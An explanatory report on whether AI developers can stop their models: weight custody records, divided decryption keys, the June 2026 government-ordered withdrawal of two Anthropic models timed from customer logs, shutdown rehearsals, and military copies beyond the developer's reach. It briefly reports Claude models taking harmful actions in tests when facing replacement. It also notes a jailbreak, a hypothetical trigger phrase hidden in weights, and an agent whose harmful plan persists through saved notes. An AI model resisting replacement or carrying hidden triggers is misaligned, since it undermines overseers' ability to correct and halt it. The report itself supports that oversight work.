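Most published work on weight security is about theft. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave the field a common scale of five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. According to a summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company that worked on the study, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and judged which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded government operations.

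The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers the highest of those levels, SL5. It assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and have up to $1 billion to spend. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 today, a level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not attackers with greater resources.

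*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. This knowledge also limits what deletion can achieve, because a company could destroy every copy of a model and still employ the people who know how to train a similar one.

Anthropic's published documents show what one developer has in place. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on weights. Besides the second approver and the limits on outgoing data, they include:

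- technical rules that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter;
- a requirement that privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour;
- central logs with automatic detection of unusual activity.

These would all supply useful entries for a custody record, and the storage rule reduces the number of places to search. But the list does not include a complete register of copies, and a company can protect its weights well without one. Anthropic's 2025 report also requires partner hosts to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, file integrity checks and access approval. A developer compiling a custody record would need to get those logs from each host.

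The February report says the ASL-3 protections are not meant to withstand governments capable of new kinds of attack or "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic acknowledges that stopping either group would take more security than it had achieved. The exclusion of insiders matters more for custody, because they are the people best placed to make an unrecorded copy.

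Future improvements are less certain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for risk reports and outside review of them, and a reviewer could reasonably ask to see the custody record. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of security goals, one of which was to start "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security. The company reported in April 2026 that it had started them. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research center GovAI, points out that the company describes such goals as "no hard commitments", so an auditor should credit only the controls that already work.

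### Stopping a model while keeping its weights

A developer may have good reasons, or a legal duty, to keep a model it has halted. The AI Kill Switch Act, if Congress passed it, would impose that duty on a company under an emergency order. If the company destroyed the weights, it would still have their fingerprints in its custody record, but nobody could run the model again to test an explanation of what went wrong.

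In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic also promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The text contains no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. If a government ordered Anthropic to delete such a model, the company would have to break its promise or challenge the order.

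Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models partly because it hopes this will make models less inclined to resist retirement. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. If that hope is right, keeping the weights could make a halt slightly easier, though a well-designed stop does not depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic also wants to keep old models for research and for users who value them, and it takes seriously the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own.

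In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promised to preserve its models' weights only for as long as the company exists, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if it fails. A custody record should name that successor. Otherwise, after a bankruptcy, creditors could sell disks that still hold dangerous weights.

A developer can reconcile most of these aims by keeping one or two encrypted copies offline, deleting the rest, and dividing control of the key. Thiergart and colleagues recommend splitting knowledge of keys between people, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve decryption. A standard method lets any two of three holders recover the key. If the key were the number 7, the developer could draw a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7 and give each holder one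 point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders could reconstruct the line and find the 7, but one holder alone could not, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

The developer, a regulator and an independent custodian could each hold one share of the key. The developer could not restart the model alone, and losing one share would not destroy the evidence. This arrangement would satisfy a preservation order and Anthropic's promise, but not someone who thinks the model should never run again, since any two holders could agree to restart it. It also covers only the copies that depend on the divided key, so the engineer's spare disk would remain a problem.

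A developer's signed statement about stored weights should therefore describe its records and its search, rather than claim that all copies have been deleted, which no one can know. An honest statement might read: "At 09:00 UTC on December 1, our custody record listed fourteen stored copies of version 3.1, including those at partner hosts. We have since deleted twelve and sealed two under a divided key. The record shows three decryptions outside the serving systems, and we have confirmed the deletion of each resulting file. We began logging decryptions outside the serving systems on May 1 and cannot account for any made there before then." An auditor can check every sentence of that statement, but it doesn't rule out a fifteenth copy that the record missed.

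## Testing the stop by real withdrawal and by rehearsal

Inventories, contracts and custody records describe what should happen when a developer orders a stop. An actual stop is more direct evidence. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

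### The order and its deadline

The order came after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5, within days of the model's release on June 9. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. At 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which cites a source at the company. Anthropic let that deadline pass. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

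Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* states that the models disappeared from public use within 90 minutes, which is wrong. Ninety minutes after the phone call was 2:30 p.m., and 90 minutes after the directive was 6:51 p.m. At least one customer was still getting answers from Fable 5 three hours after the later of those times. The episode is therefore not evidence that a developer can withdraw a model in 90 minutes.

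The directive also required less than a halt. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a license to export or transfer the models, or to give any foreign person access to them. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that when a foreign customer uses such a model, only access to its abilities crosses the border, while the weights stay in the United States. Anthropic could therefore comply by refusing requests, and had no legal reason to unload an instance or delete a file.

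### The evening of June 12, minute by minute

The best record of what followed came from a customer, Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. He ran a script that repeatedly sent "hi" to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, waiting a minute between attempts. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the end of the log. The thirty-sixth attempt got a greeting at 9:57:59 p.m. The thirty-seventh got an error at 9:59:00, with a message that Fable 5 was not available and a suggestion to use Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Willison's access therefore ended within those 61 seconds, about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

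Other timestamps come from websites that automatically copy companies' notices about faults in their services. Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's notice at 8:50 p.m., and Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) lists one from AWS at 9:26 p.m.

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and sets a 90-minute deadline | 4 h 21 min before |
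| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written directive | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Claude's app and coding tool | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:58 p.m. | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time | 4 h 37 min |
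| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's API refuses the script | 4 h 38 min |

Anthropic announced the suspension 68 minutes before Willison got his last answer from the model. The announcement was in the past tense ("We've suspended access"), and IsDown's copy of it, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists both the app and the API as affected. There may be an innocent explanation, such as staff posting the notice when they started work, or cutting off customers in groups and reaching Willison's group late. But a regulator who relied on the notice would have recorded a stop after three and a half hours, when the model was still answering the public. Press reports do not help, because they mostly repeat the company. For example, the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) attributes the news to Anthropic.

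The 4 hours and 38 minutes include the time Anthropic took to decide. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other officials argued with the administration after learning that the export rules were coming. Anthropic has not published when its engineers got the instruction, so the technical work may have taken twenty minutes or four hours. The whole period matters to a regulator who needs a model stopped, but a developer that wants to shorten it has to know how much was spent arguing.

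The record for the other companies is patchier. AWS's notice is good evidence that Anthropic asked it to cut off all users in all regions, but it doesn't show when AWS finished. GitHub gave the date of its suspension but not the hour. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch of Fable 5 on June 9 but not its suspension. Anthropic gave no times either, but it promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to "re-enable" access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that all three had lost it. Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). That is probably when Netlify's staff noticed, since Anthropic's API had by then been refusing requests for six hours.

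### How much the withdrawal proves

In some ways June 12 was a harder test than any drill, because Anthropic did not choose the day and was withdrawing a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It still ended access through its own API in one evening, and at least one large host received its instruction in time to tell customers the same night. This shows that a developer can withdraw a popular model from sale in less than a day. Anthropic did have some warning, though, because the phone call came more than four hours before the directive.

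The outside evidence that Fable 5 stopped answering is narrow. Willison's script used one account, one model name and one endpoint. It started at about 9:20 p.m. if the early attempts ran at the same pace as the last ones, and the published log ends at the first refusal. Engineers often introduce a change gradually across many servers, so a customer would get a mixture of answers and errors for a while. The single refusal in the log could have come from such a partial stop or from a complete one. Nobody outside the approved partners could test Mythos 5.

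There is also no public evidence that anyone unloaded the instances, and there is some reason to think that at least one kept running. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests before the main model answers them. Anthropic reported that with the classifier in place, Amazon's technique failed in more than 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's AI testing center tested both the old and the new safeguards. It would be hard to do this work properly without running Fable 5. Running it would not have broken the order, which left Anthropic's American researchers free to use the model. But it does mean that June 12 was a case of access revocation, and a developer can't cite it as evidence of a halt.

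We also do not know what the hosts did with their copies. AWS announced that it would revoke access, but it could do that while leaving the model loaded. Fable 5 later returned to Amazon Bedrock, which shows only that AWS had the weights by then. AWS may have kept them, or Anthropic may have sent them again.

Mythos Preview, an earlier model closely related to the two, stayed in use with Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic had given it to about 200 organizations since April, and it remained available to some of them. Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed this to Bloomberg News, according to Outlook Business. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* concludes that the shutdown "was not total". That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which described the order as covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and never claimed to have withdrawn anything else. But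 a minister who heard that night that "Mythos" was off would have been misled. A developer that claims to have stopped a model should give the version number and list the related versions that are still running.

### Bringing the models back

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 organizations, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was back on all of Anthropic's own services by 3:30 p.m. on July 1, according to 9to5Mac.

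A customer-side test from that day holds a lesson for anyone who plans to probe a stopped model. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy tried three routes to Fable 5 on Bedrock at 2:50 a.m. Eastern time:

- A route covering three US regions worked, and the model replied in two and a half seconds.
- A global route failed with an unexplained server error from Virginia, and with a complaint about data-retention settings from Tokyo.
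- A newer interface returned an error in all five regions tried, stating that the model did not exist.

A tester who had used only the second or third route would have reported that Fable 5 was still off, although AWS was already serving it to customers. An error is therefore weak evidence of a stop unless the same request worked beforehand. The wording of the error can also help show whether the model was withdrawn on purpose. Willison received an error that listed the model by name as unavailable and linked to Anthropic's statement, so the refusal was plainly deliberate, whereas a server error could have many causes.

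An answer doesn't show which model gave it, either. Classmethod's test message asked the model to confirm its name, and the reply identified it only as Claude, made by Anthropic, which would be true of dozens of versions. If a request gets an answer after a stop, the tester should ask the operator for the fingerprint of the weights file that produced the answer.

### Planning a rehearsal

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them". A developer can find out whether it has a way to stop its own model by deliberately stopping it with observers present and timing how long the stop takes.

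Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are building contingency plans and running scenarios in which an AI gets out of control. Running a scenario can mean a discussion around a table or a live stop, so a checker should ask whether anybody unloaded a model. The commitments that Anthropic made to the government after the June withdrawal cover early access for testing, faster sharing of information, joint research and a common industry standard, but not practicing another withdrawal.

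Suppose the fictional developer of version 3.1 still offers version 2.4, an older model that few people use and that it plans to retire. The developer runs version 2.4 behind its own API and in research, and three partner hosts also sell it. Before the test, the developer writes down the scope. Staff will refuse all requests to version 2.4 and unload every instance in all of these places, within 60 minutes at each host, but will leave the stored weights alone. The final report will list anything the scope leaves out, such as the copy an outside evaluator holds, as untested.

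A mistake with an older model does less damage. But a developer might be tempted to pick the easiest one to stop, perhaps one that no host carries, so an auditor should choose the model from the inventory.

The staff who carry out the stop should not know when the rehearsal will start. An outside observer can draw a random minute from a four-week period that includes nights and weekends, and tell only two people at the company. Staff will know that a rehearsal is coming, but hardly anyone can stay on special alert for a month. It also helps to begin the rehearsal before the stop itself, with a message from a pretend regulator to the company's public contact address. Much of the delay on June 12 may have come before any engineer touched a setting, and a rehearsal that begins with a clear order to an engineer would miss that delay.

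Customers need more warning than staff. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) notes that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations need a plan for one. The developer can tell customers which four-week period the rehearsal will fall in, but not the exact time, and ask each to name a fallback and test it beforehand. If a customer does nothing, the developer can redirect its requests to a newer model. A hospital that uses version 2.4 to sort urgent messages might reasonably ask for an exemption. The developer should grant it and list it, because every exemption is a deployment that the rehearsal did not stop. Someone also needs the authority to end the rehearsal early if it starts to hurt people, and the developer should report any rehearsal that ended this way along with the others.

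Withdrawing a little-used model is a poor test of whether the fallback model can handle the extra load. According to IsDown's incident list (2026), Anthropic reported raised error rates on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m. on June 12, four minutes after Willison received an API message to use Opus 4.8 instead. The list gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had had similar trouble earlier that week, so this may be a coincidence. But customers switching from a popular model all at once could easily overload its replacement, and if hospitals and banks then lose both, the developer will be under pressure to turn the first one back on. To test for this, the developer can send the fallback model a copy of the popular model's traffic for an hour and discard the answers.

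Three observers can record most of what happens during the test. One sits with the on-call team and writes down the time of each instruction. Another reads the instance counts directly from the serving software and collects the hosts' reports. The third sends requests from outside through accounts the developer cannot recognize, since otherwise the developer could pass the test by blocking only those accounts. Afterwards, the developer can also ask a few customers to check their own logs for the time of their last answer.

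### What to measure

In the fictional rehearsal, the order arrives at 02:40 UTC on a Sunday. The duty officer calls the three hosts at 02:50. Two stop the model within the hour. At the third, the engineer on call has never stopped a model before and has to wake a colleague. The last instance there answers its final request at 04:55.

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | Fictional result |
|---|---|---|
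| Order to last successful answer, own API | Request log, compared with outside probes | 22 minutes |
| Order to last instance unloaded, own API | Instance counts | 29 minutes |
| Order to last successful answer anywhere in scope | The latest time in any log | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Traffic left one hour after the order | Successful answers per minute, compared with the rate before the order | 300 of 12,000, or 2.5 percent |
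| Hosts that missed the 60-minute limit | Time from the phone call to the host's last answer | One of three, by 65 minutes |
| Time to restore, own API | Order to restart until first successful answer | 14 minutes |

The developer took 2 hours and 15 minutes to stop the model. The 22 minutes that its press office would like to publish is correct only for the API. The 2.5 percent also makes the result look better than it is, because the slow host, at 300 answers a minute, gave another 22,500 answers between the one-hour mark and its final stop. That would hardly matter for a model that writes bland marketing copy, but it could be a serious failure for one that helps people break into computer networks.

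The time to restore service is worth recording in a test of stopping, for two reasons. A company that fears it can't bring a service back quickly will hesitate to turn it off. Restore time also helps show whether staff really unloaded the model. Loading the weights onto chips takes minutes, so if the first answer arrives five seconds after the order to restart, staff had only blocked requests and never unloaded the instances. A slow restart doesn't prove that they unloaded the model, because it can have other causes.

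A good result applies only to the systems as they were that night, so a developer that adds a fourth host in the spring should at least rehearse the stop with that host. A developer need not be embarrassed by a bad result, because the test can reveal problems while little is at stake. The fictional developer risked only an old model to learn that one engineer needs training.

### What silence from 300 probes means

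The outside observer can't try every way of reaching a model sold through several clouds. Each combination of address, region, model name and account type may behave differently, and there can be tens of thousands of them. Each combination counts as one endpoint in the arithmetic that follows. The observer draws endpoints at random from a list and sends one request, or probe, to each.

Suppose that a share *p* of the listed endpoints is still live. A single random probe misses the live ones with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent probes all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The observer wants to know how large *p* could be without making complete silence too surprising. By convention, "too surprising" means a chance below 5 percent, so the limit is the value of *p* that solves

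(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

If 300 randomly chosen endpoints are probed and none answers, up to about 1 percent of all endpoints may still be live, at 95 percent confidence. If 1 percent were live, the chance that all 300 probes would miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. With 3,000 unanswered probes, the limit drops to about 0.1 percent. On a list of 50,000 endpoints, these limits are about 500 and 50 live endpoints. Cutting the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many probes, and no number of random probes brings it to zero.

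Sampling is a waste of effort when the list of deployments is short. The fictional developer in the inventory example had 200 known deployments, so an observer prepared to send 300 probes can test all of them.

The formula holds only if each probe is drawn independently at random from the whole list. Three hundred requests to one address through one account give little more evidence than a single probe. If ten hosts have equally many endpoints, spreading the probes evenly across them satisfies the formula for the whole list, but each host gets only 30. Thirty silent probes of a host cannot rule out that nearly 10 percent of its endpoints are live. If the observer distrusts one host in particular, that host needs 300 probes of its own.

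The formula also assumes that a live endpoint always answers. An endpoint that spreads requests over several regions will answer only about half the time if the model is still loaded in half of them. If every live endpoint behaved like this, 300 unanswered probes would be consistent with up to 2 percent of the listed endpoints being live, instead of 1 percent. Faulty requests can also make a live endpoint look stopped. An observer who included Classmethod's two failing routes in a test would have counted them as stopped whether or not the model was running behind them. The observer should send the whole set of probes before the stop as well as after it, and count only the endpoints that answered the first time.

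One percent of endpoints can also carry far more or less than one percent of use, since the last live endpoint might serve one forgotten test account or the host's largest customer. Request logs are better for measuring the remaining traffic, and the probes are mainly for catching errors in the logs.

These calculations cover only the endpoints on the list. An observer could send three million probes to the developer's public addresses and have every one refused while a research team at the company kept using the model through an internal address.

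### Whether retiring an old model counts

Developers and hosts routinely stop old models when they retire them. On June 1, 2026, eleven days before the Fable order, Google discontinued Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud specified that this covered both ordinary service and capacity that some customers reserve in advance. A developer might reasonably point to a long series of such retirements and ask why it should have to rehearse a stop.

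Retirements do provide some evidence that a company could halt its model. A retirement actually stops a model that customers use, and usually covers every channel through which the company sells it. It leaves the same kinds of record as an emergency stop. A company that had never managed to retire a model cleanly would be unlikely to halt one quickly.

But a planned retirement avoids the difficulties of an emergency stop. Customers get weeks of notice. Google, for example, announced on May 28 that it would retire two preview versions of its image models, and gave customers until July 17 to switch. By the last day, most of the traffic has usually gone, and staff shut off the rest at a time they choose.

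Retirement dates can also slip. GitHub planned to drop Claude Sonnet 4 from Copilot on May 1, 2026, but on that day GitHub (2026) changed the date to May 6. The delay harmed nobody and may have had a good commercial reason, but a developer that had to halt a dangerous model could not wait five more days.

Retirements also often have exceptions. When GitHub retired GPT-5.2 on June 5, the model remained available in Copilot's code review feature, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026). GitHub also announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.6 on September 1, except for individual subscribers on annual plans. "Retired" in these notices means that most customers can no longer choose the model in GitHub's product. The same model may be on sale elsewhere. GitHub neither developed these models nor decides who else may offer them, so its notices can't be evidence that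 their developers halted them.

A retirement is therefore fair evidence that a developer can stop a model eventually, but almost no evidence of how fast. An auditor who receives a list of past retirements can still learn something by asking for the log of the final day. If request counts fall to zero within minutes of the planned time on every host, the controls work. If the model is still answering a few requests three weeks later, the developer has a problem it may not know about.

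A developer could make a retirement much better evidence with little extra effort, because the model is being withdrawn anyway and its customers have already had notice and chosen a replacement. The developer could let an auditor pick the hour of the final shutdown from the last two weeks of service, keep that hour secret from the staff and the hosts, and record the same measures as in a rehearsal. To measure the time to restore, it would have to bring the model back for a few minutes before retiring it for good.

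## Copies that customers run and products built on the model

On March 20, 2026, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said under oath that the company could not stop the copies of Claude that the US military was running. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" he wrote, according to the WIRED story *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. He added that Anthropic's staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a model during an operation, and that the company could supply an update only if the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, approved it. In April, Anthropic's lawyers told an appeals court in the *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude is running on classified networks, the company has no access to it, cannot see how the military uses it, and has no technical means to disable it.

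These statements are easy to quote too broadly. Ramasamy also wrote that Anthropic "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working". He was writing about military systems, and the claim would be false for Anthropic's own API, where the company cut off Fable 5 three months later. The brief more carefully limits the claim to classified systems "under existing arrangements".

### How Claude reaches a Pentagon system

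Anthropic trains special versions of its models, called Claude Gov, for national-security customers. Its part in the deployment ends when it gives a finished version to a cloud provider or defense contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests. AIChief, a news site, describes the finished system as "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, and if that is accurate, no signal from Anthropic could reach it.

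Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't patch the model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic vs DoW 6* (2026) recounts Ramasamy's comparison of the model to a cake that a restaurant has already served. If the customer wants a different recipe, the chef has to bake another. A new version of the model goes through the same inspection, and the old one stays in service until the customer is satisfied with its replacement. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a new version, but the faulty one would keep running until the Pentagon or its host unloaded it.

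Anthropic can attest to the model file it delivered by giving the file's fingerprint, the delivery date, the recipient and its own test results, and by stating that it kept no means of access. It cannot attest to how many instances are running, or whether somebody has copied or altered the file. In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, but only the Pentagon and its contractors could show that they had deleted every copy.

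The evidence that Anthropic has no switch is unusually good for a negative claim. The government controlled the systems and had a strong motive to find a back door, yet it did not rebut Ramasamy's account. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that the government had "backed away" from its theory that Anthropic had back-door access.

A developer could still, in principle, hide a behavior in the weights by training the model to fail whenever it reads a certain phrase. Testers who did not know the phrase would be unlikely to type it, and the trigger would work without any connection to the developer. Nothing in the case suggests that Claude contains such a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

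### One side wants a switch and the other wants none

A regulator may want proof that a developer can halt a copy of its model, while a military customer wants proof that the developer cannot. No developer can satisfy both about the same copy.

In a March 2 memo, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon did not have to tolerate such a risk "at pivotal moments". But in June, the Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's ability to cut off two other models at short notice. The two positions were consistent because the departments were dealing with different copies, but a developer can face both demands in the same year.

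The developer can truthfully tell both the regulator and the military that it can halt the instances it operates but cannot halt those on closed government networks. A checker should compare what the developer has told regulators with what it has told customers and courts. If a company told a regulator that it could halt "all copies" and told the Pentagon that it had no switch, at least one of those statements would be wrong.

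The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not require Anthropic to maintain a shutdown for copies on a Pentagon network. The Act places that duty on the company that operates a system, and Anthropic would not be the operator of those copies.

### What the two courts decided

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which allowed the military to use Claude for most purposes but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and the company refused. He then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier to protect national security. Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

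In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit it. She also pointed out that Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Both actions are hard to reconcile with an expectation of sabotage.

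The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 by two votes to one. Its statute is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas summarized why the Pentagon had ample grounds for concern:

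- Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks.
- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work that government users requested, more than once.
- A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

None of these reasons requires Anthropic to be able to halt a running copy, so the ruling is not evidence that it can. When a model refuses a task because of its training, nobody at the company intervenes, and the instance keeps running and will answer the next request. In a 2025 example from the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

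The government's better argument is that it would still depend on a supplier that cannot access today's copy, because the supplier decides what goes into the next one and whether to offer it at all. Katsas said at the May hearing that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because AI would be "totally different" by then, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, similarly objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

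Commanders need to know whether their software will refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have addressed that worry by buying from another company, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". On the narrower question of whether Anthropic could switch off a running military copy, the company's evidence is much stronger than the government's.

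Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal the California decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The September ruling stands for now, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain.

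### Who could hold the switch

The Pentagon can already shut down the model on its own networks, because its staff or its host can unload it. It also told the court that it was working with cloud providers to ensure that Anthropic could not make changes on its own. A timed shutdown test would prove that the customer can stop its copy, but not that it would choose to when a regulator or the developer thought it necessary. A military might also classify the results.

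The customer and developer could also share control. Suppose that each has a 95 percent chance of acting within an hour when a stop is needed and a 1 percent chance each year of ordering a stop by mistake, and that their failures are independent. If either can stop the model alone, a needed stop fails only when both fail to act, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 percent. If both must agree, the probability falls to 0.95² = 90.25 percent. They could also add an independent officer and require any two of the three to agree.

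| Who can stop the copy | Needed stop happens within an hour | Same, if the customer refuses | Mistaken stop in a year | Can the developer stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer only | 95% | 0% | 1% | No |
| Either customer or developer | 99.75% | 95% | 2% | Yes |
| Customer and developer together | 90% | 0% | 0.01% | No |
| Any two of customer, developer and independent officer | 99% | 90% | 0.03% | No |

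The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any reasonably reliable parties. If either party can act alone, the regulator gets the proof it wants, but the developer can stop the military's copies on its own, as the military feared. If both must agree, the military is protected from the developer, but the regulator is no better off than if the customer alone held the switch, and a needed stop becomes less likely. The two-of-three rule does well in every column. It would let a developer demonstrate a stop without the customer's consent but not act on its own. However, the Pentagon would probably object to letting two outsiders overrule it in wartime, and the parties would have to find an officer they all trusted.

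All these arrangements depend on software that runs on the customer's machines. A customer with readable weights could load them into a different program that ignores the switch. A successful test therefore shows that the switch works as long as the customer leaves it in place. The switch is useful against accidents and mistakes, but weak against a customer determined to keep the model running. Weights locked to approved chips would close this gap, but the technology is still a proposal.

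Another option is for the serving software to require a new signed code from the developer every 30 days and shut down without one. On a closed network, staff could carry the code in on a disk. The developer could then show that it could stop the copy within 30 days without a remote connection. But the developer could still shut the model down by withholding the code, which would not reassure the Pentagon, and a lost disk could shut down a model that soldiers were relying on. For military copies, the most realistic arrangement is probably a switch that the customer holds and regularly tests in front of an inspector with the right security clearance.

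### What continues after access ends

Most businesses that build products on a model reach it through an API, so the developer or host can cut off the model's answers. What the product does next depends on software that other people control.

Suppose a bookkeeping company's product uses a model for three jobs, and the developer withdraws the model at noon. At two the next morning, a program that the model wrote in the spring sends 3,000 payment reminders as usual, because it doesn't need a model to run. A second program sends new invoices to the model for a fraud check and receives an error. It may then hold every invoice or approve every one, depending on how a programmer set it up. An agent does the third job and keeps its plan and notes in a file on the company's server. The agent's program switches to another developer's model, which reads the notes and continues the work. If the developer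 withdrew the first model because it had been pursuing a harmful plan, the replacement may adopt that plan from the notes.

Code that a model wrote can still run after the model is withdrawn, and often nothing marks which lines the model wrote. The government accepted this distinction between a model and its code even while it was removing Claude from military systems. The Justice Department told the court in California that the supply chain risk designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national-security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That position is reasonable if the worry is that a supplier might interfere with a running model. But if the model had been writing flawed code, halting it would not fix the flaws, and customers would have to search their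 own files for them.

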